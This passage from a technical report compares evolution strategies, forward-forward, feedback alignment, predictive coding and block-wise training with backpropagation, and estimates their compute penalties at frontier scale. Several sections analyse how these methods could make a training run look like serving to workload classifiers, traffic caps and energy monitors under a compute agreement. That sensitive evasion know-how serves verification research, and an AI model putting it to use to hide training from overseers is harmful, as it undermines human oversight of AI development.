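Their claim that evolution strategies preserve abilities better than GRPO depends on Pass@32. GRPO did better on all three models when scored on single answers, which are closer to what HellaSwag measures. But the worst average loss under evolution strategies was half a point, so the large decline that Abdi and colleagues saw isn't inevitable.

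What made the difference? Ba and colleagues blame overfitting to the 200 puzzles, since their own models trained on thousands of problems and saw each one only twice. Noise may matter as much. With standardised rewards, each update adds a random change of about α/√N to every parameter, where α is the step size and N the population. These changes accumulate like a random walk, so after T updates their typical size is

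α × √(T/N)

For the GSM8K runs, with α = 0.00025, N = 32 and about 230 updates, the formula gives 0.0007. If the changes were pure noise, just over half would be smaller than 0.0005. The measured share was 48% to 51%, so nearly all the change in those models was probably noise. For 500 updates with the settings that Qiu and colleagues used on Countdown, the formula gives 0.002, three times the GSM8K figure. If Abdi and colleagues kept that step size, their model accumulated much more noise, and kept accumulating it for 300 updates after it had stopped improving at Countdown.

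Both explanations fit the results. The two studies differ in task, amount of data and number of updates, so comparing them can't separate the causes. In either case, a developer could stop earlier, use more data or enlarge the population. The formula also implies that long runs are harder, because ten times as many updates at the same step size would need ten times the population to keep the noise constant, and therefore a hundred times the total computation.

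The Pass@32 results suggest that evolution strategies have a real advantage. GRPO trains the model towards the kinds of answer that already work, which makes its answers more reliable but less varied. On GSM8K and the five other tasks, GRPO left Pass@32 below the original model's level in most comparisons. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) also found that evolution strategies keep a wider range of solutions, although its team overlaps with Qiu's. It cites evidence that outputs stay closer to the original model's than they do under reinforcement learning. This fits with the large movement in the weights if most of that movement doesn't affect behaviour.

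### What does it take in compute and time?

The studies hold different things equal when they compare the methods, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

| Comparison | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters, competition mathematics | Operations | Pass@1 rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and 5.2 with GRPO; Pass@32 rose 1.5 and 0.6 |
| Abdi and colleagues, Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, four tasks | Answers per update | GRPO ahead by 3 to 4 points |
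| Sarkar and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters, Countdown | Time on one GPU | 35% with EGGROLL, 23% with GRPO |
| Chaubard and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters, use of software tools | Neither operations nor time | 79% in 24 updates with 1.5-SPSA, 77% in about 285 with backpropagation |

Ba and colleagues count two operations per parameter for each token of an answer under evolution strategies, and eight under GRPO: two for the model's forward pass, two for a forward pass through the original model (used to keep the trained model from straying too far from it) and four for the backward pass. An evolution strategy can therefore process four times as many answers with the same computation. Even so, its gain in single-answer accuracy was less than half of GRPO's.

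By the same count, the evolution strategy in Abdi and colleagues' comparison used about a quarter of GRPO's computation per update. It came within 4 points of GRPO on the Qwen model, but on Countdown with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model it reached only 15.2%, against GRPO's 37.6%. Their Countdown scores for the Qwen model also differ widely from those of Qiu and colleagues. GRPO reached 56.4% in one study and at most 27.8% in the other, so neither study's ranking of the methods is secure.

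The 24 updates in the last comparison took a lot of computation. If the tool-use runs tested 160 directions per update, as on SST-2, each update took as much computation as 107 backpropagation updates on a batch of the same size, and the 24 together took about nine times as much as the 285 backpropagation updates.

In these results, reinforcement learning without backpropagation took anywhere from less compute than backpropagation to several times as much, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In pretraining, by contrast, even hundreds of times as much GPU time did not close the gap. No comparison covers a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the population-size results give no sign that the compute penalty grows quickly with model size.

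### Reinforcement learning already looks like serving

A GRPO run alternates between ordinary inference, in which the model writes thousands of answers, and training, in which the machines run forward and backward passes over those answers, combine gradients and update the weights. Inference takes a large share of the time because the model produces each answer one token at a time.

The training phase still takes a substantial share of the computation. In Ba and colleagues' count, the backward pass makes up half of all operations, or 40% if the machines generate the answers first and then run a separate forward pass to prepare for the backward pass. A workload classifier that caught the training phases could detect the run, even if it classified every other phase as serving.

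Evolution strategies remove those phases. The machines run inference on slightly different models, pausing briefly to change the weights. They no longer have to store gradients, activations or Adam's averages, or exchange gradients with each other. With 32 directions per update, they have to share only 32 rewards, or 128 bytes at 4 bytes each.

Rebuilding the update on every machine limits large pretraining runs but is hardly an obstacle here. Ba and colleagues tested each direction on 64 problems, so unless the answers were very short, rebuilding the update took well under 1% as much arithmetic as generating them. Some implementations still move a lot of data between GPUs. Chaubard and colleagues send all the updated weights to every GPU after each update, which is about 26 GB for a 13-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. The method doesn't require this, and Ba and colleagues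 avoid it by having each GPU apply the update itself.

An agreement that let companies serve existing models but banned all further training would therefore be hard to enforce with gradient-based checks alone. A cluster that is allowed to run a capable model has the hardware to improve it by reinforcement learning, provided the operator can change the weights. The improvements can be large, such as the rise from 7% to 33% on AIME problems, but they require a pretrained model to start from.

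## Can layers learn from local signals instead of a full backward pass?

Layers can learn without a backward pass through the whole network, and in 2026 one such method pretrained language models of up to 2 billion parameters almost as well as backpropagation. But that method still uses backpropagation inside large blocks of layers. Learning rules that use no backpropagation have worked only on much smaller problems.

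An evolution strategy gives the whole model one score, while a local learning rule gives each layer or block its own signal. In ordinary training, the update to a weight is an error signal multiplied by the weight's input. Most local rules keep this product and change only the source of the error signal, so most still produce updates with one number per parameter.

### One forward-forward update by hand

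Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses a real example with its correct label (the positive example), and the other uses an example with a wrong label (the negative example). Training adjusts each layer to be more active for positive examples and less active for negative ones.

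A layer's goodness, G, is usually the sum of its squared outputs. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the layer's loss as

log(1 + e^(θ − G₊)) + log(1 + e^(G₋ − θ))

where G₊ and G₋ are the goodness of the positive and negative examples and θ is a threshold between them.

Take a layer with one neuron and two inputs. The first input is 1 if a picture contains a horizontal bar, and the second is 1 if the attached label is "seven". The weights are 1 and 0.5, and the threshold is 1. A picture of a seven with the right label has inputs (1, 1), which give an output of 1.5 and a goodness of 2.25. The same picture labelled "four" has inputs (1, 0), an output of 1 and a goodness of 1. The update then takes four steps:

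1. A logistic function turns each goodness, minus the threshold, into a probability that the example is positive. This gives 0.78 for the right label and 0.50 for the wrong one, so the errors are 0.22 and 0.50.
2. The goodness changes with each weight at a rate of twice the output times the input, which is (3, 3) for the positive example and (2, 0) for the negative one.
3. The layer multiplies each rate by its error and subtracts the negative example's result from the positive one's, which gives (−0.33, 0.67).
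4. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.967 and 0.567.

The goodness is now 2.35 with the right label and 0.93 with the wrong one, and no other layer was involved. The layer scales its outputs to a standard length before passing them on. According to *Mono-Forward* (2025), this stops the next layer from copying the goodness it receives. To classify a new picture, the network tries every label and chooses the one with the highest total goodness. A language model that worked this way would need about 50,000 passes to choose one token from GPT-2's vocabulary.

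Forward-forward falls further behind backpropagation as networks get deeper, and Wu and colleagues give two reasons. All the layers change at once, so each one learns from inputs that keep shifting. The layers' responses to different inputs also become more alike with depth, which leaves later layers with less information for telling those inputs apart. Wu and colleagues' proof of the first effect gives only an upper limit on the resulting error and applies only near the starting weights, although they also saw training stall in an experiment.

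ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has long been the standard test for such methods. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of the field, lists 26.2% as the best forward-forward accuracy on it. A standard network trained with backpropagation reaches 76.2%.

### Forward gradients

*Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin et al., 2022) proposes another replacement. The method picks a random direction z, calculates the exact slope of the loss along z during the forward pass, and moves the weights by the slope times z. Its estimates are as noisy as the two-point method's.

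It also takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the same as backpropagation. Each layer's output changes both because its own weights change and because its input changes, so calculating the total change takes two multiplications per weight on top of the one in the ordinary forward pass.

In *Scaling Forward Gradient with Local Losses* (2022), Ren and colleagues reduced the noise in the gradient estimate by perturbing the neurons' outputs instead of the weights. A layer that is 8,192 wide has 67 million weights but only 8,192 outputs. They also gave separate parts of the network their own losses, so each random test had fewer outputs to cover. In *NoProp* (2025), Li, Teh and Pascanu report that Ren and colleagues' method reached 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

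Language modelling is much harder for the method. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) describes a 16-million-parameter GPT-2-style model whose output layer learned from an exact gradient and whose remaining layers, the trunk, learned from forward gradients. Its perplexity was 387, compared with 150 for backpropagation. A perplexity of 387 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 387 equally likely tokens. A model trained entirely with forward gradients scored 2,885, worse than the 668 reached by leaving the trunk at its random starting values.

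Liu and colleagues recommend treating forward gradients as a rough upper bound on what ordinary zeroth-order methods can achieve, because forward gradients use the exact slope. If that is right, the 2,885 result suggests that noise from random directions is the main obstacle to zeroth-order pretraining, and that measuring the loss more precisely would not help much.

### Random feedback in place of exact errors

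In the four-parameter network, backpropagation multiplied the output error of −1 by the second layer's weights, 1 and 2, to get the first layer's error signals, −1 and −2. Direct feedback alignment multiplies the output error by fixed random numbers instead. If those were 0.5 and 1.5, the signals would be −0.5 and −1.5. With an input of 2, the entries for a₁ and a₂ would be −1 and −3, whereas in the true gradient they are −2 and −4.

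Each layer gets its signal directly from the output, so all layers can update at the same time. Random feedback can work because the forward weights gradually align with it during training, which makes the updates more like those of backpropagation.

Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, tested whether feedback alignment was good enough for language models. They used it and backpropagation to train transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. For each method, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each compute budget. Loss fell more slowly with feedback alignment, scaling as compute to the power −0.040, compared with −0.071 for backpropagation.

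With those exponents, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 15% with backpropagation and 9% with feedback alignment. Cutting the loss by 10% takes about 4.4 times the compute with backpropagation and 14 times with feedback alignment. Filipovich and colleagues found that feedback alignment was not the better choice at any compute budget, even when they assumed that its feedback and weight updates required no compute. They also found that feedback alignment worked better if each transformer block received the random signal and then used backpropagation internally.

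*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) improved the feedback by replacing the random numbers with a small network for each part of the model, which learns to imitate the layers above. The paper divided each model into three parts and used backpropagation within each part. The table gives the models' ImageNet accuracy, in per cent.

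| Model | Backpropagation | Random feedback | Learned feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 (convolutional) | 69.2 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 73.6 | 0.7 | 66.3 |

Dividing the network into more parts lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained with learned feedback reached 85.4% when divided into four parts and 81.5% when divided into 16, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation.

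Weight Mirror, which trains separate feedback weights to match the forward ones, came closest to matching backpropagation on ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad report an error of 23.4% for a ResNet-50, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. But the better the feedback weights match the forward ones, the more closely the computation resembles ordinary backpropagation, so this method would do little to hide a training run.

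### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding comes from a theory of how the brain processes sensory information. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network adjusts its activity to reduce the mismatches before it changes any weights.

Suppose a network has two weights in a row, so that h = ax and y = bh, with a and b both equal to 1. An input of 2 gives an output of 2, and the right answer is 3. Backpropagation would increase both weights in proportion to 2. Predictive coding fixes the output at 3 and lets h move to the value with the smallest energy:

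½(h − 2)² + ½(3 − h)²

It settles at 2.5, halfway between the two, which leaves an error of 0.5 at each layer. Each weight then changes by its layer's error times its own input, or 0.5 × 2 = 1 for a and 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 for b. Both changes have the right sign, but they are smaller than backpropagation's and not quite in the same proportion.

Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle twice, first freely and then with a weak force pulling the output towards the right answer. The weight update is the difference between the two settled states' effects on the weights, divided by the strength of the pull. With a strength of 0.01 in the same network, h moves only from 2 to 2.0098, and the updates are 1.96 and 1.97. A weaker pull would bring them closer to the 2 that backpropagation gives.

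*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) uses this weak pull with predictive coding. A deep network needs many rounds of adjustment to settle, which is the practical difficulty on a GPU. Each round takes about four operations per parameter, two to make the predictions and two to pass errors between neighbouring layers. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a version that matches backpropagation on small images but uses about 100 times as much computation.

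Depth has been another problem. Salvatori and Forasassi say performance drops beyond about seven layers, because the errors concentrate near the output and early layers receive almost no signal. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained residual networks with up to 128 layers by changing how the network scales its weights, but only on simple classification tasks.

Salvatori and Forasassi join the ends of a short network to form a loop of at most four hidden layers. The signal can go round the loop many times as the network settles, which gives the effect of depth without many layers. They used this design to solve 99.3% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles and to train a transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The transformer matched a looped network of the same size trained with conventional gradients, but that doesn't show how it would compare with an ordinary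 transformer.

The strongest equilibrium propagation results in Al Mubasher and Awad's survey are an 11.7% error rate on CIFAR-10, within about 0.6 points of backpropagation, and some work on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They found no language-model results.

### Blocks that train on their own

Block-wise methods cut the network into a few pieces and give each its own loss. In NoProp, every block sees the picture and a version of the right label with random noise added, and learns to recover the clean label. Its loss is

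‖û(z, x) − u‖²

where x is the picture, z the noisy label, u the clean label in numerical form and û(z, x) the block's guess. A weight on this loss depends on the amount of noise. When the trained network classifies a picture, the first block starts from pure noise, and each block passes a slightly cleaner label to the next.

Blocks can therefore train without waiting for one another, although each still uses backpropagation internally. NoProp's best version reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.6% for backpropagation, and 46.1% on the harder CIFAR-100, compared with 47.8%. A simpler version used 0.64 GB of memory on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.17 GB for backpropagation. But the baseline was weak, since backpropagation reached 92% on CIFAR-10 in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

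*DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) extended the denoising idea to transformers, including language models, and reported results that matched end-to-end training. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) points out that those language models no longer learn by predicting the next token. Shing and colleagues evaluated them on the quality of their generated text, so the results provide little evidence about the usual pretraining loss.

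Moon and colleagues kept the usual loss. They split transformers with about 125 million and 400 million parameters into two or four blocks and attached a small extra network, called an auxiliary head, to every block but the last. Each head predicts the next token from its block's output, and the developer discards the heads after training. Each block passes its activations to the next without receiving errors back from it.

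At 400 million parameters and with equal amounts of text, the best loss with two blocks was 0.027 nats higher than backpropagation's 2.418, and the best loss with four was 0.062 nats higher. The heads added 22% to the computation with two blocks and 48% with four.

With four blocks, the first could already predict the next token almost as well as the whole model, and the later ones added little. Training the first block to also predict the token after next improved the final loss, perhaps because the block then kept information that later layers could use. Training every auxiliary head to do this made the result worse.

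### Two billion parameters and two blocks

*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the earlier blocks some information from the end of the network. Every language model ends with a readout, a large matrix that turns its last set of numbers into a score for each token. Block-wise methods normally give each head its own readout. In SOLO, the heads all use a read-only copy of the final block's readout from the previous step.

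Sharing the readout moved the blocks' error signals closer to those of backpropagation. In a 40-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity between the two sets of signals rose from 0.52 with separate readouts to 0.70 with a shared one. Yin and colleagues then pretrained larger models on 15 billion tokens. The table gives these models' perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText.

| Parameters | Backpropagation | SOLO, two blocks | SOLO, four blocks |
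|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.0 | 29.1 | 31.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.6 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| 2 billion | 20.9 | 21.6 | 22.2 |

The gap narrowed as the models grew, from 3.6% to 3.1% with two blocks and from 11.2% to 6.1% with four. On six tests of general ability, the two-block models' average accuracy was at most half a point below that of models trained with backpropagation. The heads added 11–13% to the computation. This is a far better pretraining result than any zeroth-order method has achieved.

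It is still far from a frontier run. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 18,000 times as many operations as training the 2-billion-parameter model with backpropagation would take, and SOLO has no results on mixtures of experts. The 2-billion-parameter model was also trained on only 7.5 tokens per parameter, while Moon and colleagues used 20.

More importantly for verification, SOLO removes very little of the backward pass. The models' 24 layers are split into two blocks, and each block runs ordinary backpropagation through its 12 layers. Yin and colleagues did not try splitting the 340-million-parameter model into eight blocks, which would have added 89% to the computation.

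Al Mubasher and Awad's survey found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on full-size ImageNet or a GPT-class language model. SOLO, published a month later, does not change that finding because it sends error signals back through the layers within each block, which their definition of a strictly local rule excludes.

### Why the copies still exchange gradients

In the forward-forward example, the layer's update was (−0.33, 0.67), and a copy of the model that saw a different picture would get a different update. The copies therefore have to combine their updates, just as they do with ordinary gradients. The same is true of feedback alignment, predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and block-wise training.

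Evolution strategies avoid this exchange by using shared seeds, but most local rules can't, because their updates depend on the activations that a particular piece of text produced, and no seed can reproduce those. Forward gradients that perturb the weights are an exception, since one slope and one seed are enough to rebuild the update. Perturbing the neurons' outputs instead, as Ren and colleagues did to reduce the noise, makes the long messages necessary again.

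For a 2-billion-parameter model, an update at two bytes per parameter is 4 GB, so each exchange would take more than an hour under the proposed cap of 1 MB per second. Filipovich and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both pretrained across GPUs with data parallelism, so they still had to exchange updates.

Sending the errors and inputs used to compute a layer's update, instead of the update itself, reduces communication only when each copy of the model processes few tokens per update. For one token, the update is the product of a list of errors and a list of inputs. In a layer 8,192 wide, the two lists have 16,384 numbers between them, while the full update has 67 million. But each additional token needs another pair of lists, so beyond about 4,000 tokens the full update is smaller. Large pretraining runs normally give each copy far more tokens than that per update.

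An operator could also avoid the exchange by training a single copy and placing its blocks in different groups of chips. Local learning suits this arrangement because only activations pass between the groups. Yin and colleagues slowed the link between two halves of a model to 1 gigabit per second, which cut the speed of backpropagation by 51% and that of SOLO by 1.2%.

That link was still 125 times as fast as the proposed cap. For a model 2,048 wide, the activations take about 4 KB per token, so a cap of 1 MB per second would let through about 244 tokens per second. Training on 15 billion tokens at that rate would take nearly two years, whereas four A100s in Yin and colleagues' setup processed the same amount of text in about three days. Compression could let the operator send more tokens per second, and Moon and colleagues note that activations are easier to compress than the errors that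 backpropagation sends the other way.

### What happens to the other signals?

When a model trains on local signals with one block per pipeline stage, only activations pass between stages, as in serving. A verifier could therefore no longer tell training from serving by the direction of traffic inside a group of chips.

Most of the energy signal remains when layers learn from local signals. Block-wise training still uses about six operations per parameter for each token, plus the operations in each block's output head. Feedback alignment applied to every layer separately needs about four, twice as many as serving, because it skips the calculation that carries errors from layer to layer but still computes an update for every weight. Forward-forward also needs about four per example, and it pairs each real example with a false one that must be processed too.

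Training with local signals uses less memory than a full backward pass, but still more than serving. With two blocks, SOLO cut memory per GPU for the 340-million-parameter model from 29.6 GB to 15.8 GB. Each block can discard its activations as soon as it has updated, but the machine still stores gradients and the optimizer's averages. Blocks that update at different moments might also replace one large power dip with several smaller ones, though none of these studies measured power during training.

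The table compares the families. Compute is in operations per parameter for each token or input, and backpropagation uses about six.

| Family | What replaces the full backward pass | Compute | Traffic between copies | Largest demonstrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-forward | Each layer compares right and wrong examples | About 8, including the false example | As large as gradients | Image classifier, 26% on ImageNet |
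| Forward gradients | Slope along a random direction | About 6 | One number per direction if the weights are perturbed; otherwise as large as gradients | 16-million-parameter language model |
| Direct feedback alignment | Output error sent through random or learned connections | About 4, or nearer 6 with backpropagation inside blocks | As large as gradients | 1.3-billion-parameter fully connected network, on climate data; 1.07-billion-parameter transformer, on a tiny text dataset |
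| Predictive coding | Activity settles to reduce prediction errors | About 4 for each round of settling, plus the update | As large as gradients | 128-layer classifier; small transformer on WikiText-103 |
| Equilibrium propagation | Comparison of two settled states | Many rounds of settling, twice | As large as gradients | Image classifier on CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet |
| Block-wise training | A separate loss for each block, with backpropagation inside | About 6.7 in SOLO with two blocks | As large as gradients | 2-billion-parameter language model |

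### Training with light and analogue circuits

These compute figures assume digital chips. Other hardware could make some of the methods much more efficient, especially feedback alignment, whose central operation is multiplication by a fixed random matrix. Passing laser light through a material that scatters it performs this multiplication. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, built a processor on this principle that can do the equivalent of 1,500 trillion operations per second using less than 30 watts.

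They used it to help train the 1.07-billion-parameter transformer in the table. Of those parameters, 330 million received the optical signal directly. The model learned from only 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue and could read 24 tokens at a time. Training took about 20 hours, compared with two for backpropagation. They also trained the 1.3-billion-parameter network in the table, a simpler kind of model, to predict surface temperatures around the world. In a speed test on a very deep and wide network of that simpler kind, the optical method was about as fast as backpropagation.

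Only the random multiplication ran on the optical device. The forward pass and the backpropagation inside each block still ran on ordinary chips, where a verifier could monitor them. Filipovich and colleagues also found that feedback alignment was a worse choice than backpropagation for language models even if the feedback took no compute, which makes this design less appealing.

Analogue circuits would matter more for predictive coding and equilibrium propagation. A GPU has to simulate the network settling over many rounds, while a suitable circuit would settle by itself as its currents and voltages reached equilibrium. A verifier could not estimate the amount of training on such a circuit from a GPU's energy use per operation, and the circuit would not have the usual NVIDIA counters. An agreement would need to cover these machines by name, although none of these studies used one to train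 a language model.

Chips built only for inference are a worse fit for local rules than for zeroth-order methods. Most local rules still have to multiply errors by activations and store an update for every weight, and these chips may do that poorly or not at all.

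## How much more compute would a frontier-scale run need?

Pretraining a frontier model with forward passes alone would probably take at least thousands of times as much compute as backpropagation. Reinforcement learning on a finished model would take between one and about ten times as much compute as it does with backpropagation. Nobody has tried either at frontier scale, so both estimates extrapolate from much smaller models and depend heavily on their assumptions.

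### Equal loss, not equal steps

The compute penalty is the number of operations a method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number backpropagation needs to reach the same loss. Comparing runs after the same number of steps or amount of text can hide most of this penalty. EGGROLL's largest pretraining run beat its backpropagation baseline on the same amount of text, but it used about 22,000 times as many operations.

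*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) models the part of the loss that more compute can remove as K/(ρC)^β, where C is compute, K and β are constants, and ρ is an optimizer's efficiency relative to a reference. An optimizer with ρ = 0.01 has a penalty of 100 at every budget, meaning it needs 100 times as much compute as the reference to reach the same loss.

The compute penalty is the same at every scale only if both methods have the same scaling exponent, β. If a method has a smaller β than backpropagation, its penalty grows with the size of the run. With Filipovich and colleagues' exponents for feedback alignment (0.040) and backpropagation (0.071), the penalty grows about sixfold for every tenfold increase in backpropagation's compute. A small penalty in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that the penalty would be small in a run of 10²⁷ operations.

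### The worst case

A two-point method that tests n directions per update needs 2n forward passes. A backpropagation step on the same text takes about as much compute as three. Malladi and colleagues' worst-case limit on the step size means that the method also needs (d + n − 1)/n times as many steps, where d is the number of parameters. The penalty is therefore

(2n/3) × (d + n − 1)/n = 2(d + n − 1)/3

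The population size has little effect on the compute penalty. With a population of only a few directions, the penalty is about 2d/3, where d is the number of parameters, but training takes an impossible number of steps. Keeping the number of steps within twice backpropagation's requires a population as large as d, which raises the penalty to 4d/3.

The worst-case compute penalty, 2d/3, is about 670 million for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 670 billion for one with 1 trillion. Training the smaller model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations with backpropagation, so with the penalty it could take up to 8 × 10²⁸, equal to 80 frontier runs of 10²⁷ operations each.

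*The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a fixed budget of 20,000 loss evaluations, and found that using one direction per step worked better than averaging 10 or 100. This suggests that larger populations don't save compute, though they are still useful because many machines can share the work.

A cleverer algorithm could not avoid the factor of d on every problem. Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that the increase in tests from having many parameters multiplies the increase from requiring high accuracy, even for algorithms that choose each test based on all earlier results. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a lower bound for equally adaptive algorithms on bowl-shaped losses.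 Like Duchi and colleagues' theorem, both bounds cover only the hardest problems.

### Three assumptions that would lower it

If the loss curves in only a few directions, the effective rank r replaces d in the formula. A penalty of 1,000 would then require an effective rank of about 1,500, whatever the model's size. *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) proves that a random two-point method can achieve this kind of saving on nonconvex problems if it accepts only steps that lower the loss.

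Their condition limits the curvature at every parameter setting whose loss is below the starting loss. In fine-tuning, the starting loss is already low, so the condition covers only models at least that good. In pretraining, it covers almost every model that is better than random guessing, which makes it much harder to satisfy. Measuring the effective rank directly would help, but *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation.

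**A different perturbation for each piece of text.** Instead of testing every direction on the whole batch, a developer can test each direction on a single sequence. The same compute then covers many more directions, but each result also reflects the peculiarities of one sequence. Let B be the number of sequences in the batch and ν the variance of the gradient between sequences, divided by the gradient's squared length. Using the variance formulas of Chaubard and colleagues, the saving comes to about

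(B + ν)/(1 + ν)

The measured ν was 8.3 on parts of four very small experts. With DeepSeek-V3's batch of 15,360 sequences, that would give a roughly 1,650-fold saving. But if sequences really varied so little, backpropagation could use a much smaller batch and save almost as much. Developers have reason to enlarge a batch only while the noise from sampling text still matters, so ν is usually not far below B and the saving is roughly twofold.

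Sarkar and colleagues found that the amount of text did not limit their runs. When they varied batch size and population size separately, one sequence for every 4,096 population members was enough to reach nearly the best loss.

Splitting a model into N independent experts with separate losses divides the noise, and therefore the worst-case penalty, by about N. In practice, less noise doesn't always mean less compute. Chaubard and colleagues measured 118 times less relative noise with 256 experts than with a single model of the same total size. Yet in about 17 hours of training, the 256 experts used 124 times as many GPU-hours as two experts did and reached a loss only 0.07 bits per byte lower.

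| Assumption | Penalty at 1 billion parameters | Penalty at 1 trillion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 670 million | 670 billion | Proofs about the hardest problems |
| Separate directions for each sequence, well-chosen batch | 330 million | 330 billion | Variance formula |
| 1,000 independent experts | 670,000 | 670 million | Noise measured with up to 256 small experts |
| Effective rank of 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Indirect, and only from fine-tuning |

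The penalty grows with model size unless the effective rank is low. The argument that zeroth-order pretraining could need little compute therefore depends mostly on effective rank, which nobody has measured in a large language model.

### Savings that stay the same size

The formula above already accounts for the compute that forward-only training saves by skipping the backward pass. Ma and colleagues found that a forward-only estimate took 66% as long as an AdamW step, which matches the expected ratio of two forward passes to three.

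Testing each direction once instead of twice could cut compute by up to another factor of two. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) does this by comparing each member with the rest of the population instead of with its opposite. In equal time, this gave statistically significant gains in 11 of 14 settings, or nine after correcting for multiple tests, on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Low-precision arithmetic may give a similar saving, since an H100 runs 8-bit integer operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But developers can also run much of backpropagation in 8-bit formats, as DeepSeek did, so the net saving is smaller.

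The larger saving is in memory, since Ma and colleagues found that ordinary training takes 3.5 to 9 times as much as inference. Using less memory doesn't reduce the number of operations, but skipping the recalculation of activations does, by up to a third of backpropagation's usual compute.

The remaining advantage is access to inference chips. Ma and colleagues cite a finding by Cast AI, a cloud software company, that GPUs in tens of thousands of business clusters averaged only 5% utilisation. At that rate, an operator would have 19 idle chips for every busy one. Companies that serve frontier models probably keep their chips much busier.

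Multiplying the most generous figures (2 for single tests, 2 for precision, 1.33 for recalculation and 19 for idle chips) gives an advantage of about 100 times. This advantage does not grow with the model, so in the worst case, going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters cancels all of it.

### What do the measured curves imply?

The most useful data come from the 8.4-million-parameter models of Chaubard and colleagues. After 50 GPU-hours, backpropagation reached 1.47 bits per byte with one model and 1.55 with two experts. No zeroth-order run reached these scores, so estimating the extra compute needed requires extrapolating the zeroth-order curves well past their last points.

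Two simple curves fit the losses at 50 and 100 GPU-hours equally well. In one, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same amount. In the other, each doubling lowers it by the same percentage, so each reduction is smaller than the last.

| Model | Zeroth-order loss at 50 and 100 GPU-hours | Penalty if each doubling removes an equal amount | Penalty if each doubling removes an equal percentage |
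|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.06, 2.93 | 5,200 | 136,000 |
| Two experts | 2.79, 2.63 | 230 | 1,070 |

Two points are too few to show which curve is right, and the estimates for the single model differ by a factor of 26. The fits also count GPU-hours instead of operations, and the hardware and training recipes differed. Most of these problems probably make the penalty look too small. Backpropagation had almost stopped improving by 50 hours, so it may have nearly reached its score much earlier. The zeroth-order curves may also flatten. The fit with a penalty of 230 implies that two experts would match backpropagation after about 11,000 GPU-hours, but the 256-expert system was still at 2.47 after 41,900.

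Even so, the single-model penalties of 5,200 to 136,000 are well below the worst case of 5.6 million for a model of that size. In the formula, they correspond to an effective rank of roughly 8,000 to 200,000. If the effective rank stayed in that range as models grew, the penalty for a frontier model would be the same. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the lower penalty would rise to about 400 million for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size.

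EGGROLL's figure of 22,000, from a network of about 5 million parameters, is in the same range. That penalty is relative to plain SGD, and it would probably be higher relative to Adam. At 355 million parameters, Ma and colleagues could not have calculated a finite penalty, because their two-point run stopped improving. They say that the gap "is not a constant-factor slowdown".

### Chips, months and energy

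Suppose a developer wants a model as good as one that backpropagation could train with 10²⁷ operations. The table assumes H100 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of their peak at 16-bit precision, and use 1.4 kilowatts, including a share of the server and cooling. It leaves out the work of rebuilding updates on every copy of the model, which would add to the totals for forward-only training.

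| Penalty | Operations | Chips needed to finish in 9.5 months | Time on 1 million chips | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (backpropagation) | 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 1 month | 1 TWh |
| 10 | 10²⁸ | 1 million | 9.5 months | 10 TWh |
| 100 | 10²⁹ | 10 million | 8 years | 100 TWh |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 100 million | 79 years | 970 TWh |

A run that needed 10 times as much compute as backpropagation would be very expensive but possible for the richest companies and states. At 100 times, it would draw about 14 gigawatts for most of a year. At 1,000 times, it would use roughly a quarter as much electricity as the United States uses in a year. Newer chips are more efficient, but they would help backpropagation just as much.

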